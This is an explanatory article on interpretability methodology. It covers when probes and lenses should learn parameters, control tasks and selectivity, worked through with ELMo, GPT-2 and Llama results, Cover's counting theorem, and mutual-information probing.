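# When an interpretability method should be allowed to learn parameters of its own

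## What it means for a method to learn, and the two ways of being wrong

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks store internally and how they compute with it. Engineers design the procedure that trains a network, but the billions of numbers it produces are unlabeled, so researchers need methods for interpreting them. Some methods use only the network's own parts, while others are models with their own parameters, which researchers train on data. Training helps a method find information in an unfamiliar form, but it also means that a clean result may reflect what the method learned rather than what is in the network.

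### One sentence inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin".

To get there, a transformer first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, meaning a list of numbers, for each one. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 numbers and 32 layers follow, according to *jspace-lenses*, a public set of files for reading that model. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each reads it, computes something and adds the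 result back in:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the vector partway through the layer, after attention has added its share. This running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it. An activation is the vector that the network holds at one layer and one position, such as the residual stream at the word "Dallas" after layer 12. At the end, the model multiplies the last position's vector by a fixed unembedding matrix, $W_U$, to give every token in the vocabulary a score, and "Austin" scores highest.

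If the model worked out the answer in steps, some intermediate activation should represent "Texas", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. This representation is hard to find because the coordinates of the residual stream have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behavior. "Texas" may therefore lie along any direction in the 4,096-dimensional space, and the direction may differ at each layer, so a reading method needs some way to determine it.

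### Trained parameters and researchers' choices

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, fit four common methods into one formula. Each method multiplies an activation $x$ by a table of directions $D$ and applies a simple function:

$$z = \sigma(xD)$$

Each entry of $z$ scores one feature that people can read, or can at least try to label. The methods differ in where $D$ comes from. In the logit lens, $D$ is the model's own unembedding matrix, which the researcher applies to a middle layer as if it were the last. The logit lens is the only one of the four methods that needs no training data, and it is a parameter-free method in the strict sense. A probe is a classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a labelled property, so its $D$ is learned. For a yes-or-no property in Llama 3.1 8B, the probe learns 4,096 weights and an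 offset. A probe is therefore a fitted method, and the target of the fit is what its weights are trained to match, here a set of human labels.

The researcher also makes choices that training does not, such as the layer, the prompts and the labels, and these can mislead just as badly. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes a probe's score as a function of the probe, the network and the data used to train each. Most of those choices remain when the method has no parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines the study of circuits, the sets of components that researchers consider responsible for a behaviour. It varies seven kinds of defensible analytic choice in combination and finds that the evidence does not hold across them.

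Choosing a setting by its result can also amount to fitting by hand. Someone who runs the logit lens at all 32 layers and reports the one where "Texas" ranks highest has searched over a parameter, the layer, even though the lens itself learns none. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) likewise treats trying one estimator after another until one succeeds as a search, and does not count the final success as evidence.

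The methods in use have quite different targets:

| Target of the fit | Example | What the fit produces |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Logit lens | Nothing new; the network's own unembedding matrix does the reading |
| The model's own derivatives | Jacobian lens | One matrix per layer, which estimates how a change there affects the final layer |
| The model's output | Tuned lens | A matrix and an offset per layer, which bring the reading close to the model's final prediction |
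| The activations | Sparse autoencoder | A large dictionary, of which a few active entries rebuild each activation |
| Human labels | Probe | Weights that predict a property such as part of speech |
| An algorithm | Alignment map | A transformation that matches parts of the activations to the algorithm's variables |
| A written description | Verbalizer | A language model that takes in an activation and describes it in words |

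The Jacobian lens is a borderline case of learning. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* builds it by averaging the network's derivatives over a thousand prompts, without using labels or optimizing a score. But for a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, this produces a matrix of nearly 17 million numbers per layer, all of which depend on the prompts used.

Further down the table, more of the target comes from people. Derivatives, outputs and activations come from the network itself, while labels, algorithms and descriptions bring in someone's idea of what ought to be there. How much of the target comes from people is separate from how many parameters the method trains. A tuned lens has about 17 million trained parameters per layer of Llama 3.1 8B and a two-class probe has 4,097, but the probe starts from a human concept and the lens does not.

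### Supplied structure and missed structure

An auditor can be wrong by reporting structure that came from the method and isn't in the network, or by missing structure that is in the network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a famous case in which the method supplied the structure it found. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the day found regions of the salmon's brain that significantly predicted the emotional content, because the scientists had tested a great many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons* describes a similar test on BERT, an early language model from Google, with its trained weights replaced by random ones. A simple probe on the activations for 300 sentences from film reviews still predicted their sentiment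 with some success, although the network had learned nothing about sentiment. Random weights pass along a scrambled record of which words came in, and the probe could learn from that record which words go with praise.

The logit lens tends to miss structure because it assumes that every layer stores information in the coordinates of the final layer. *Verbalizable Representations* reports that in early layers it gives unreadable output where the Jacobian lens finds meaningful content, so unreadable output is not evidence that the content is absent. Fitted methods can miss structure too. A linear probe can fail to find a property because the network stores it in a nonlinear form, which is why Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count "low accuracy, therefore not encoded" among the improper uses of probing.

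Reducing one error tends to increase the other. A larger and more complex set of candidate explanations is more likely to contain a spurious one that fits, as *The Dead Salmons* argues. But if the set is smaller, even the best candidate may describe the network badly. No amount of flexibility protects against both errors, so protection requires controls outside the fit.

### Recoverable, simply recoverable, used

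Suppose a probe reads the activation at the final "is" and names the right state for 95% of prompts like the one about Dallas. Its owner might claim any of the following:

- the information can be recovered from the activation;
- it can be recovered by simple means, usually a linear function;
- the network uses it.

The claim that a probe can recover information from an activation is a weak one. If the activation holds only the name "Dallas", a large enough probe can learn some geography from its training labels and output "Texas". The knowledge of which state Dallas is in would then be in the probe.

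Simple recovery leaves less room for this, though even a linear probe can memorize a list of cities. The architecture also gives a reason to keep recovery linear. Every layer reads the residual stream through a linear map, so anything a linear probe can extract, the next layer could also extract in its first operation, though it may not do so.

A probe's score doesn't depend on what later layers do with the activation. Belinkov reports an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks on data where some linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the networks' activations. *What Would Falsify It?* calls such a property "encoded but inert".

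The usual test of use is an intervention: change the activation during a run and see whether the output changes as predicted. A simple version deletes a probe's direction $w$ from the activation $h$:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

One way to test whether a network uses what a probe finds is to remove the direction the probe reads. If the network relied on that direction, its performance should drop. Results have been mixed. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a language model and found, in Belinkov's summary, that high probe accuracy did not necessarily go with a large drop in performance. Giulianelli and colleagues instead adjusted activations in the direction that improved a probe for subject-verb agreement, and the model got better at agreement. So probes sometimes find what a network uses, but an auditor can't tell when from their accuracy.

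Lindsey and colleagues ran this kind of test on the Dallas prompt. Their candidate for "Texas" came from a fitted method, a replacement model with 30 million learned features that approximates the original. They treated what it showed as a hypothesis. To find features for California, they ran a second prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Then they returned to the Dallas prompt in the original model, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that a "Texas" step feeds the answer, because the prediction was specific and the group had fixed its feature labels before measuring the effects. They also found a shortcut running alongside this step, so it is not the only route to the answer.

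An intervention that leaves the output unchanged does not prove that the information goes unused, because a redundant pathway may take over. A changed output does not prove much about the particular variable either, since a hard enough push along any of many directions will disturb a network. *What Would Falsify It?* therefore compares the effect with that of a direction fitted to shuffled labels. If the shuffled direction does equally well, the claim about the variable fails. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that an effect from one chosen deletion does not yet prove that only the deleted part holds the information.

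### A perfect fit to coin tosses

A linear probe can supply a lot of structure of its own in a space of 4,096 dimensions, despite its simplicity. A theorem that the information theorist Thomas Cover worked on in the 1960s shows how much.

There are $2^p$ ways to sort $p$ points in $N$ dimensions into two classes. Let $C(p,N)$ be the number of these labellings that a flat boundary (a hyperplane through the origin) can separate without error. The theorem assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that any $N$ or fewer of them are linearly independent.

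Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one point at a time. Each separable labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when some separating boundary passes through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so $C(p,N-1)$ labellings extend in both ways. Hence

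$$C(p+1,N) = C(p,N) + C(p,N-1),$$

and repeated substitution gives

$$C(p,N) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{i}.$$

If we collect 2,000 activations from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, then $p = 2{,}000$ and $N = 4{,}096$. The binomial terms are zero after $i = 1{,}999$, so the sum includes every nonzero term and equals $2^{1999}$. Doubling it gives $2^{2000}$, the number of possible labellings. So if we label each activation "deceptive" or "honest" by tossing a coin, some linear probe will match all 2,000 labels. Linear algebra gives the same answer, because the probe has 4,096 unknowns and only 2,000 independent equations to satisfy. The argument doesn't depend on what the activations contain, so it would also hold for random noise.

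The share of labellings a linear probe can separate falls sharply around two points per weight, which Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives as the capacity of such a classifier. At 8,192 points, the probe can separate exactly half of all labellings. At 9,000, the formula puts the share below one in a quadrillion. The formula also assumes general position, which real activations can violate. If two prompts give identical vectors and the coin gives them opposite labels, no probe can separate them. But with 2,000 varied texts, an auditor learns almost nothing from a perfect score on the training data.

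Held-out data, meaning examples not used in training, show that the probe's perfect fit does not generalize. If the coin is tossed to label 2,000 fresh activations, the new tosses are independent of the old ones, so the finished probe gets about 1,000 right, give or take about 22. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Cover's report explains why the perfect fit did not help. When the training points do not outnumber the dimensions, a new point is always ambiguous, meaning that some of the boundaries that fit the training data put it in one class and others put it in the other.

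*Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the smallest number of random dimensions in which two labelled groups of activations remain linearly separable. This measure has no parameters to train. If 2,000 activations are labelled by coin toss, Cover's formula gives an even chance that the two groups are linearly separable in 1,000 dimensions. Labels that follow a real division in the activations should need far fewer dimensions.

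When each example's label is set by its own coin toss, a probe that memorizes the labels fails the held-out test. If each city gets one toss instead, every prompt about Dallas has the same label. A probe that has only memorized each city's label then passes, because the same cities appear in the training and held-out prompts. Control tasks use random labels fixed to each word in this way to measure how much a probe can memorize.

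## Part-of-speech probes tested against random labels

A part-of-speech probe predicts from a word's activation whether the word is a noun, a verb or something else. By the late 2010s researchers had reported high accuracy for many such probes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) argued that this accuracy didn't necessarily show that the networks had learned some grammar, because a probe might have learned the tags of individual words from its own training labels, using the network's activations only to identify each word. They devised the control task to test this.

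### One random tag per word

A control task has the same inputs and the same set of possible labels as the real task, but the labels are random. Each word type (a distinct word, such as "walk", as opposed to one of its occurrences) gets one random tag and keeps it in every sentence. If $C(v)$ is the tag for word type $v$, the labels for a sentence $x_1,\dots,x_T$ are

$$f_{\text{control}}(x_1,\dots,x_T) = \big(C(x_1),\dots,C(x_T)\big).$$

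*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) breaks the job into two steps: draw a tag for each distinct word, then relabel the whole corpus to match. For a language with only five words and five tags, the result might look like this:

| Word | Real tag | Control tag |
|---|---|---|
| the | determiner | verb |
| they | pronoun | noun |
| dogs | noun | verb |
| walk | noun or verb, depending on the sentence | pronoun |
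| long | adjective | determiner |

Suppose the training data are "they walk the dogs" and "the long walk", and the held-out sentence is "the dogs walk", with control labels verb, verb, pronoun. All three words occurred in training, so a probe that has memorized the control label for each of the five training words gets every label right. The same lookup doesn't work for the real tag of "walk", which appeared in training once as a verb and once as a noun, so the probe needs context to tell which it is here.

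Five tags can be assigned to five words in $5^5 = 3{,}125$ ways. The researchers draw one of these assignments at random, so the network could not have learned it from text. The probe must therefore learn it from its own training labels.

Testing on held-out sentences does not reveal whether a probe has memorized the random label assigned to each word, because the same words recur across sentences. Hewitt and Liang give a perfect memorizer's maximum accuracy as the share of held-out words that also occur in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. If 95% of the held-out words occurred in training, the memorizer would score at least 95%.

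Holding out words as well as sentences would prevent probes from relying on memorized word labels, but it would be difficult for parts of speech because English has few determiners and pronouns. It also changes what the control measures. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the frequency statistics of words and short word sequences from the activations of Pythia, a family of open language models. Their training and test sets had no sequences in common, so the control probes could not use memorized labels and did worse than a constant guess. The control scores were negative, so selectivity, which is the real score minus the control score, was higher than the real score.

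### What probes memorized from ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested their control on ELMo, a language model that predates the widespread use of transformers. ELMo computes a vector for each word from its letters, then runs two recurrent layers over the sentence in both directions. They took activations from the first recurrent layer for 39,832 training sentences of the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated collection of English text with 45 part-of-speech tags. They drew the control tags in proportion to how often the real tags occur.

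The linear probe multiplies the activation by one matrix and picks the tag with the highest score. The other probes are small neural networks with one or two hidden layers, by default of 1,000 units each. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

Each cell below gives real accuracy, control accuracy and selectivity, in that order. Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

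| Probe | Default | With dropout of 0.4 | Squeezed to ten dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 / 71.2 / 26.0 | 97.1 / 67.3 / 29.8 | 97.0 / 64.0 / 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 / 92.8 / 4.5 | 97.5 / 93.4 / 4.1 | 97.2 / 80.6 / 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 / 93.2 / 4.2 | 97.4 / 94.1 / 3.4 | 97.2 / 81.7 / 15.4 |

The default probe, which has one hidden layer, gets 97.3% of the real part-of-speech tags right and the linear probe gets 97.2%, so real accuracy alone gives little reason to choose between them. They differ much more on random tags, where the default probe gets 92.8% right and the linear probe gets 71.2%. Because the default probe learns arbitrary tags so well, its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about ELMo's grammar. The linear probe has less of this problem, but it still learns many of the random tags.

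Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten lowers real accuracy by 0.1 points and control accuracy by 12.2. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes of the usual size have far more capacity than tagging requires. But control accuracy doesn't depend only on the number of parameters. The squeezed linear probe also passes the activation through ten numbers, so it has as many weights as the ten-unit network, but it lacks the network's ReLU, a function between the two weight matrices that sets negative numbers to zero. Control accuracy is 80.6% with the ReLU and 64.0% without it.

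Dropout, which sets a random share of a network's inputs and hidden values to zero during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe at the time. It made the linear probe more selective but both networks with hidden layers slightly less so. This is probably because dropout mainly reduces the gap between training and held-out accuracy, and a memorized word list works almost as well on held-out sentences as on training sentences. Training on fewer sentences improved selectivity for part of speech, which suggests that the real tags take fewer examples to learn than the random ones. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also improved selectivity, but only within a narrow range of strengths.

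Hewitt and Liang also found that the probes with a hidden layer were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment". But these probes often tagged the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the treebank tags it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probes picked up one sign that the word was plural and another that it was a name, and combined them into a category the network had not assigned. Hewitt's blog post on the work, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, calls this the probe confounder problem, in which a flexible probe can assemble the answer from signals that have little to do with the property in question.

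### Dependencies, and a misquoted number

The second task was to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. For example, "dogs" depends on "walk" in "they walk the dogs". The answer is a position in the sentence, so a random tag would not work as a control label. Hewitt and Liang instead randomly assigned each word type one of three rules, so that its answer was always the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last word. They used a bilinear probe instead of the linear one, which scores a pair of words by multiplying both activations with a learned matrix.

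The last column shows settings that they picked by hand with the help of selectivity:

| Probe | Default | With dropout of 0.4 | Hand-picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 89.0 / 82.4 / 6.6 | 90.4 / 73.7 / 16.7 | 91.0 / 83.1 / 7.9 |
| One hidden layer | 92.3 / 93.0 / −0.7 | 93.8 / 93.1 / 0.7 | 90.5 / 84.3 / 6.2 |
| Two hidden layers | 93.9 / 92.0 / 1.9 | 94.7 / 93.5 / 1.3 | 92.8 / 89.8 / 3.0 |

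The paper's running text reports a selectivity of 16.7 for the default bilinear probe and 1.3 for the default two-layer probe, but those numbers belong to the versions with dropout. The correct default figures are 6.6 and 1.9, which reduces the bilinear probe's lead from 15.4 points to 4.7 and weakens the paper's support for simple probes. The text also states that the hand-picked settings beat dropout in every case, but they don't for the bilinear probe.

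Unlike with part of speech, the simpler probe is less accurate on dependencies. Even after Hewitt and Liang tuned for selectivity, the two-layer probe found 92.8% of the dependencies and the bilinear probe 91.0%. They infer that ELMo stores some of its syntax in a form that a bilinear function cannot read. An auditor who always chose the most selective probe would miss that syntax.

A selectivity of −0.7 means only that the random rules were easier to learn than the real structure, not that the network has no information about dependencies. Wang and colleagues also found negative selectivity, at all 19 points they measured in Pythia's training, when probes predicted how long a word's dependency link is and how deep the word sits in the sentence's tree. They explain that a linear probe can easily read a word's identity from the residual stream, whereas length and depth depend on the rest of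 the sentence. Selectivity on both tasks still rose steadily during training, so the probes were picking up something the network acquired, and zero is not a natural threshold for selectivity.

### Which of ELMo's layers knows more grammar

Several earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison and also measured selectivity. They added a baseline, Proj0, which runs an untrained recurrent network over ELMo's word vectors.

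| Source of the activations | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | One hidden layer: accuracy | One hidden layer: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proj0 (untrained) | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

The linear probe is 0.6 points more accurate on the first layer and 5.4 points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to the first layer being closer to the input, which makes it easier for a probe to identify each word. That alone may explain the first layer's small advantage in accuracy.

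Without selectivity, the untrained baseline, Proj0, would have been misleading. ELMo's second layer beats it by only 0.3 points in accuracy with a linear probe and trails it by 0.1 with a probe that has a hidden layer, which suggests that training added almost nothing about parts of speech. But the linear probe's control accuracy, calculated by subtracting selectivity from accuracy in the table, is 75.7% on Proj0 and 65.2% on the second layer. Word identity is harder to read from the trained layer, yet the probe does just as well on the real tags. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe must be relying on something the network learned.

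That seems right, but it doesn't show what the network learned. The second layer might make "walked" and "talked" harder to tell apart while keeping what they have in common. The probe would then do worse on random tags but no worse on real ones, even if the layer held only each word's usual part of speech, not its role in the sentence. Hewitt's blog post is suitably cautious about the comparison between the layers, saying the result "merely reopens the question". The pattern is also less uniform than the paper suggests. For dependencies, the bilinear probe was slightly less selective on the second layer, scoring 6.2 there and 6.7 on the first.

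### The control score depends on the network too

Hewitt and Liang say that only the probe itself can learn a control task. This seems to imply that control accuracy measures the probe alone, and so should stay about the same when the network changes. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting*.

They worked with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and compared the trained model with a copy whose weights they had reset at random. Besides a linear probe and one with hidden layers, they tried a method of their own. It puts 200 trained vectors in front of the sentence and lets GPT-2 itself produce the tag. Each cell gives real and control accuracy:

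| Method | Trained GPT-2 | Random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.56 / 48.75 | 38.84 / 35.76 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.01 / 69.58 | 47.89 / 45.71 |
| Prompting | 94.28 / 74.48 | 13.14 / 7.66 |

Control accuracy fell in every row, and very sharply for prompting. The two checks also gave opposite results for prompting. Its selectivity on the trained network is the lowest of the three methods, at 19.80 points, which suggests it is the most prone to memorizing. But on the random network it barely beats the 12.58% accuracy of always guessing the most common tag, so it seems to learn the least on its own.

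The objection is valid within limits. The network contains no information about the random tags, but the probe has to identify the word from the activation before it can look up the tag. Any probe will therefore get a higher control score if the network makes words easier to identify. Low selectivity can thus have a harmless cause: the method is good at reading everything in the activation, including word identity.

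It is less of a problem for the comparison of ELMo's layers, which depended on control accuracy varying between representations. It does rule out treating the control score as a fixed property of the probe, like its number of weights, because the score also depends on the network, the data and the training procedure.

This makes selectivity hard to compare between studies. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) report 96% real accuracy, 63% control accuracy and a selectivity of 33 for a nonlinear probe on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. They describe this as in line with probes that other researchers have accepted, and it does match Hewitt and Liang's best linear probe. But they used 17 tags, while Hewitt and Liang used 45, and they stopped training the control probe after as many steps as the real one had taken, which may well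 be too few to memorize thousands of arbitrary tags.

### What selectivity can still establish

For a single network and dataset, the control score shows how much of a probe's accuracy memorization could explain. If a probe gets 97.3% of real tags and 92.8% of random ones right, memorization could explain nearly all of its accuracy, so that accuracy is not good evidence that the network encodes part of speech. A probe that gets only 64% of the random tags right cannot have stored a separate tag for every word.

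A probe can score much higher on real tags than on random ones while using only the form of each word, because real tags have patterns that random ones lack. Most English words ending in "-ly" are adverbs, for instance, so a probe can learn one association for them, whereas the control task requires hundreds. The difference between the scores therefore doesn't measure how much of the accuracy is due to the network. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes the related objection that the best model for a control task is a pure memorizer, so such a task is an odd stand-in for a language task.

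The control supports only the conclusion that the probe did not succeed merely by storing an arbitrary label for each word. Barez and colleagues make a stronger claim in their 2026 survey, that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

Selectivity is more dependable for rejecting a probe's result than for confirming it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) used nonlinear probes to look for answers in activations where the logit lens had found none. On an object-color task, the probes put the right answer among their top ten guesses more than 82% of the time. These results would have counted as six discoveries, but the control showed that all six were false positives. The probes relied on how often each color occurs as an answer. There are few common colors, so a list of ten will usually include the right one.

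### Controls for other shortcuts

Probes can also use shortcuts other than word identity. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a probe that separated different kinds of reasoning problem with 100% accuracy. The problems also differed in source, number of answer options, and response length. Accuracy fell to chance once the part of the activations that these features could predict was removed. Assigning each word a random tag would not have revealed this shortcut, because the probe did not need to recognize words.

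*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) probes for the number of characters in a word and rejects the standard control, arguing that a token's identity does not contain its spelling. This is a good argument for words absent from the probe's training data, but if a word appears in both the training and test data, a probe could memorize its character count as easily as its part-of-speech tag.

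Other studies use the same name for a control that no longer serves its original purpose. In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) trained probes to predict the answers to multiple-choice questions from the activations of a vision-language model. As a control, they assigned each question a random letter from A to D. No question occurs twice, so memorizing the letters doesn't help on held-out questions, and control accuracy must be near 25%. Selectivity is therefore roughly accuracy minus chance. Such a control can detect a leak between training and test data, but it doesn't measure how well a probe memorizes inputs that recur.

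In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) designed their controls around a shortcut they had reason to expect. They took the activation at each token of a chain of thought (the steps a model writes before answering) in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and inserted it into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" otherwise, and trained a linear probe to predict the label from the activation.

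The probes did well on 25 reasoning tasks, with a mean AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random activation that recovers the answer above a random one that doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5. But activations from early in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting an activation's position in the chain and predicting the usual success rate there.

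They therefore trained two control probes for each task. The "origin" control gives every activation at a given position the same random label, which is Hewitt and Liang's design with positions in place of words. These probes averaged an AUROC of 0.615 for Llama and 0.599 for Qwen, so position is partly readable. The "within-position" control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. This keeps each position's true success rate but randomizes which questions succeed there. These probes reached only 0.552 and 0.532, which leaves a mean selectivity of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. These selectivities are differences in AUROC, so they are not comparable with the percentage points in the ELMo results.

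The within-position control is more informative than the origin control because it preserves the real relationship between the shortcut and the label. Its score estimates how well a probe could do on the actual task using only the shortcut, whereas the origin control shows only whether a probe could learn arbitrary labels for positions. A similar control for parts of speech could shuffle the true tags among the occurrences of "walk", so that the word kept its proportion of nouns and verbs. The within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model, though it was only 0.042 for Qwen on a task about judging causes. Position therefore does not explain the probes' success, but something else that varies at a given position might, such as which word the chain has reached.

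*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a similar control on networks trained on small algorithmic tasks, such as tracking whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. It swaps whole sequences of labels between inputs, which preserves whatever a probe could learn from position. On the odd-even task, the control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, which is what position alone would give, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%. Position therefore explains little of the real probes' success.

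A harder case arises when the label is membership in a set. Auditors who want to know whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training can train a probe to separate the suspect questions from fresh ones, but any difference in topic or style will also separate them. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) therefore calls for a two-part control. The first part repeats the analysis with random labels. The second is a text-only baseline, the best classifier one can build from surface differences such as length, punctuation and character sequences, without using the internal computations of the model under audit.

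The surface classifier distinguished the two sets in WikiMIA, which splits Wikipedia text by date, with about 85.6% accuracy. A probe's success on WikiMIA is therefore no evidence that the model remembers anything. Random labels would not have revealed this problem, because shuffling the labels removes the difference in style between the sets along with every other difference. On splits of the Pile, the text collection on which Pythia was trained, the surface classifier scored between 49.0% and 52.1%, so a probe's success there would be stronger evidence that the model remembers the text.

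Braun also found that subtracting the control's accuracy from the probe's, as selectivity does, can create false alarms. In simulations without contamination, a test based on this difference raised an alarm 3% of the time when the surface classifier had 96 features and 99% of the time when it had 1,200. The larger classifier generalized worse, which made the probe look better by comparison. Braun's alternative compares how accuracy changes from layer to layer with a baseline from two halves of the fresh set. This baseline is a noisy estimate. On a model whose developers had deliberately put test questions into its training data, one result looked significant at $p = 0.0075$, but $p$ rose to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for the noise.

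## How large a probe should be when results are counted in bits

Selectivity favors probes that are bad at memorizing, which usually means small ones. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers should instead use the most accurate probe they can train, however large, if the goal is to measure how much information an activation carries about a label.

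### The argument for the best available probe

The argument starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. For a label $Z$ that takes the value $z$ with probability $p(z)$,

$$\mathbb{H}(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z).$$

The mutual information between the label and an activation $H$ is the amount by which knowing the activation reduces this uncertainty:

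$$I(H;Z) = \mathbb{H}(Z) - \mathbb{H}(Z\mid H).$$

Nobody can compute the last term directly, because it depends on the true probability of each label given each activation. A probe supplies estimated probabilities $q$ instead. Its average loss, known as the cross-entropy, has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 q(Z\mid H)] = \mathbb{H}(Z\mid H) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. The loss is therefore at least as large as the remaining uncertainty, so $\mathbb{H}(Z)$ minus the loss is at most the mutual information. A better probe has a smaller divergence, so it gives a closer estimate.

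Hewitt and Liang asked whether an accurate probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a "false dichotomy", because a probe can learn to predict labels from activations only if the activations carry information about the labels. That is correct as long as the probe is tested on held-out data, because it can reach a low loss on training data by memorization alone.

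### Why a layer cannot add information

The same framework has an awkward consequence. Let $X$ be the text. The chain rule for mutual information splits what $X$ and $H$ jointly reveal about $Z$ in two ways:

$$I(X,H;Z) = I(X;Z) + I(H;Z\mid X) = I(H;Z) + I(X;Z\mid H).$$

The network computes $H$ from $X$ without any randomness, so the activation reveals nothing new to someone who already has the text. That makes $I(H;Z\mid X)$ zero, and

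$$I(H;Z) = I(X;Z) - I(X;Z\mid H) \le I(X;Z).$$

By the data-processing inequality, a layer can lose information that the text carries about the label, but it cannot add any. If no two texts ever produce the same activation, the activation identifies the text, so the layer holds exactly as much information about parts of speech as the raw sentence. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that this holds for BERT. They concluded that a perfect probe would measure how far a word's context determines its tag, which is a fact about language, and would teach us nothing about BERT.

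Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, have since proved the assumption for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models. They show that the activation at the last token is a very smooth function of the network's weights. For any two different prompts, the weight settings that give both the same activation must therefore either fill the whole space of weights or take up none of its volume. They rule out the first possibility by constructing a setting that gives the two prompts different activations. Random initialization therefore has zero probability of producing a collision, where two prompts share an activation, and gradient descent does not create one later. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no collisions.

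The theorem applies to untrained networks as well as trained ones, so both have the same mutual information with any label. Measuring mutual information therefore cannot reveal what a network learned in training.

The strongest possible reader is still the right one for some purposes. For example, someone deciding whether it is safe to store activations from private conversations should ask what the best available method could extract. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that recovers a prompt exactly from one layer's activations by trying vocabulary tokens at each position in turn. But efficiently recovering the prompt from the last activation alone is still an unsolved problem, even though that activation identifies the prompt.

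### How much BERT gained over word vectors

Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. They call this comparison a control function. It is a function $c$ that strips information from the activation, here by identifying the word and looking up its fastText vector. The gain is the information lost in doing so:

$$G = I(H;Z) - I(c(H);Z).$$

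For each estimate they trained 50 neural networks of various sizes and kept the one with the lowest loss on validation data.

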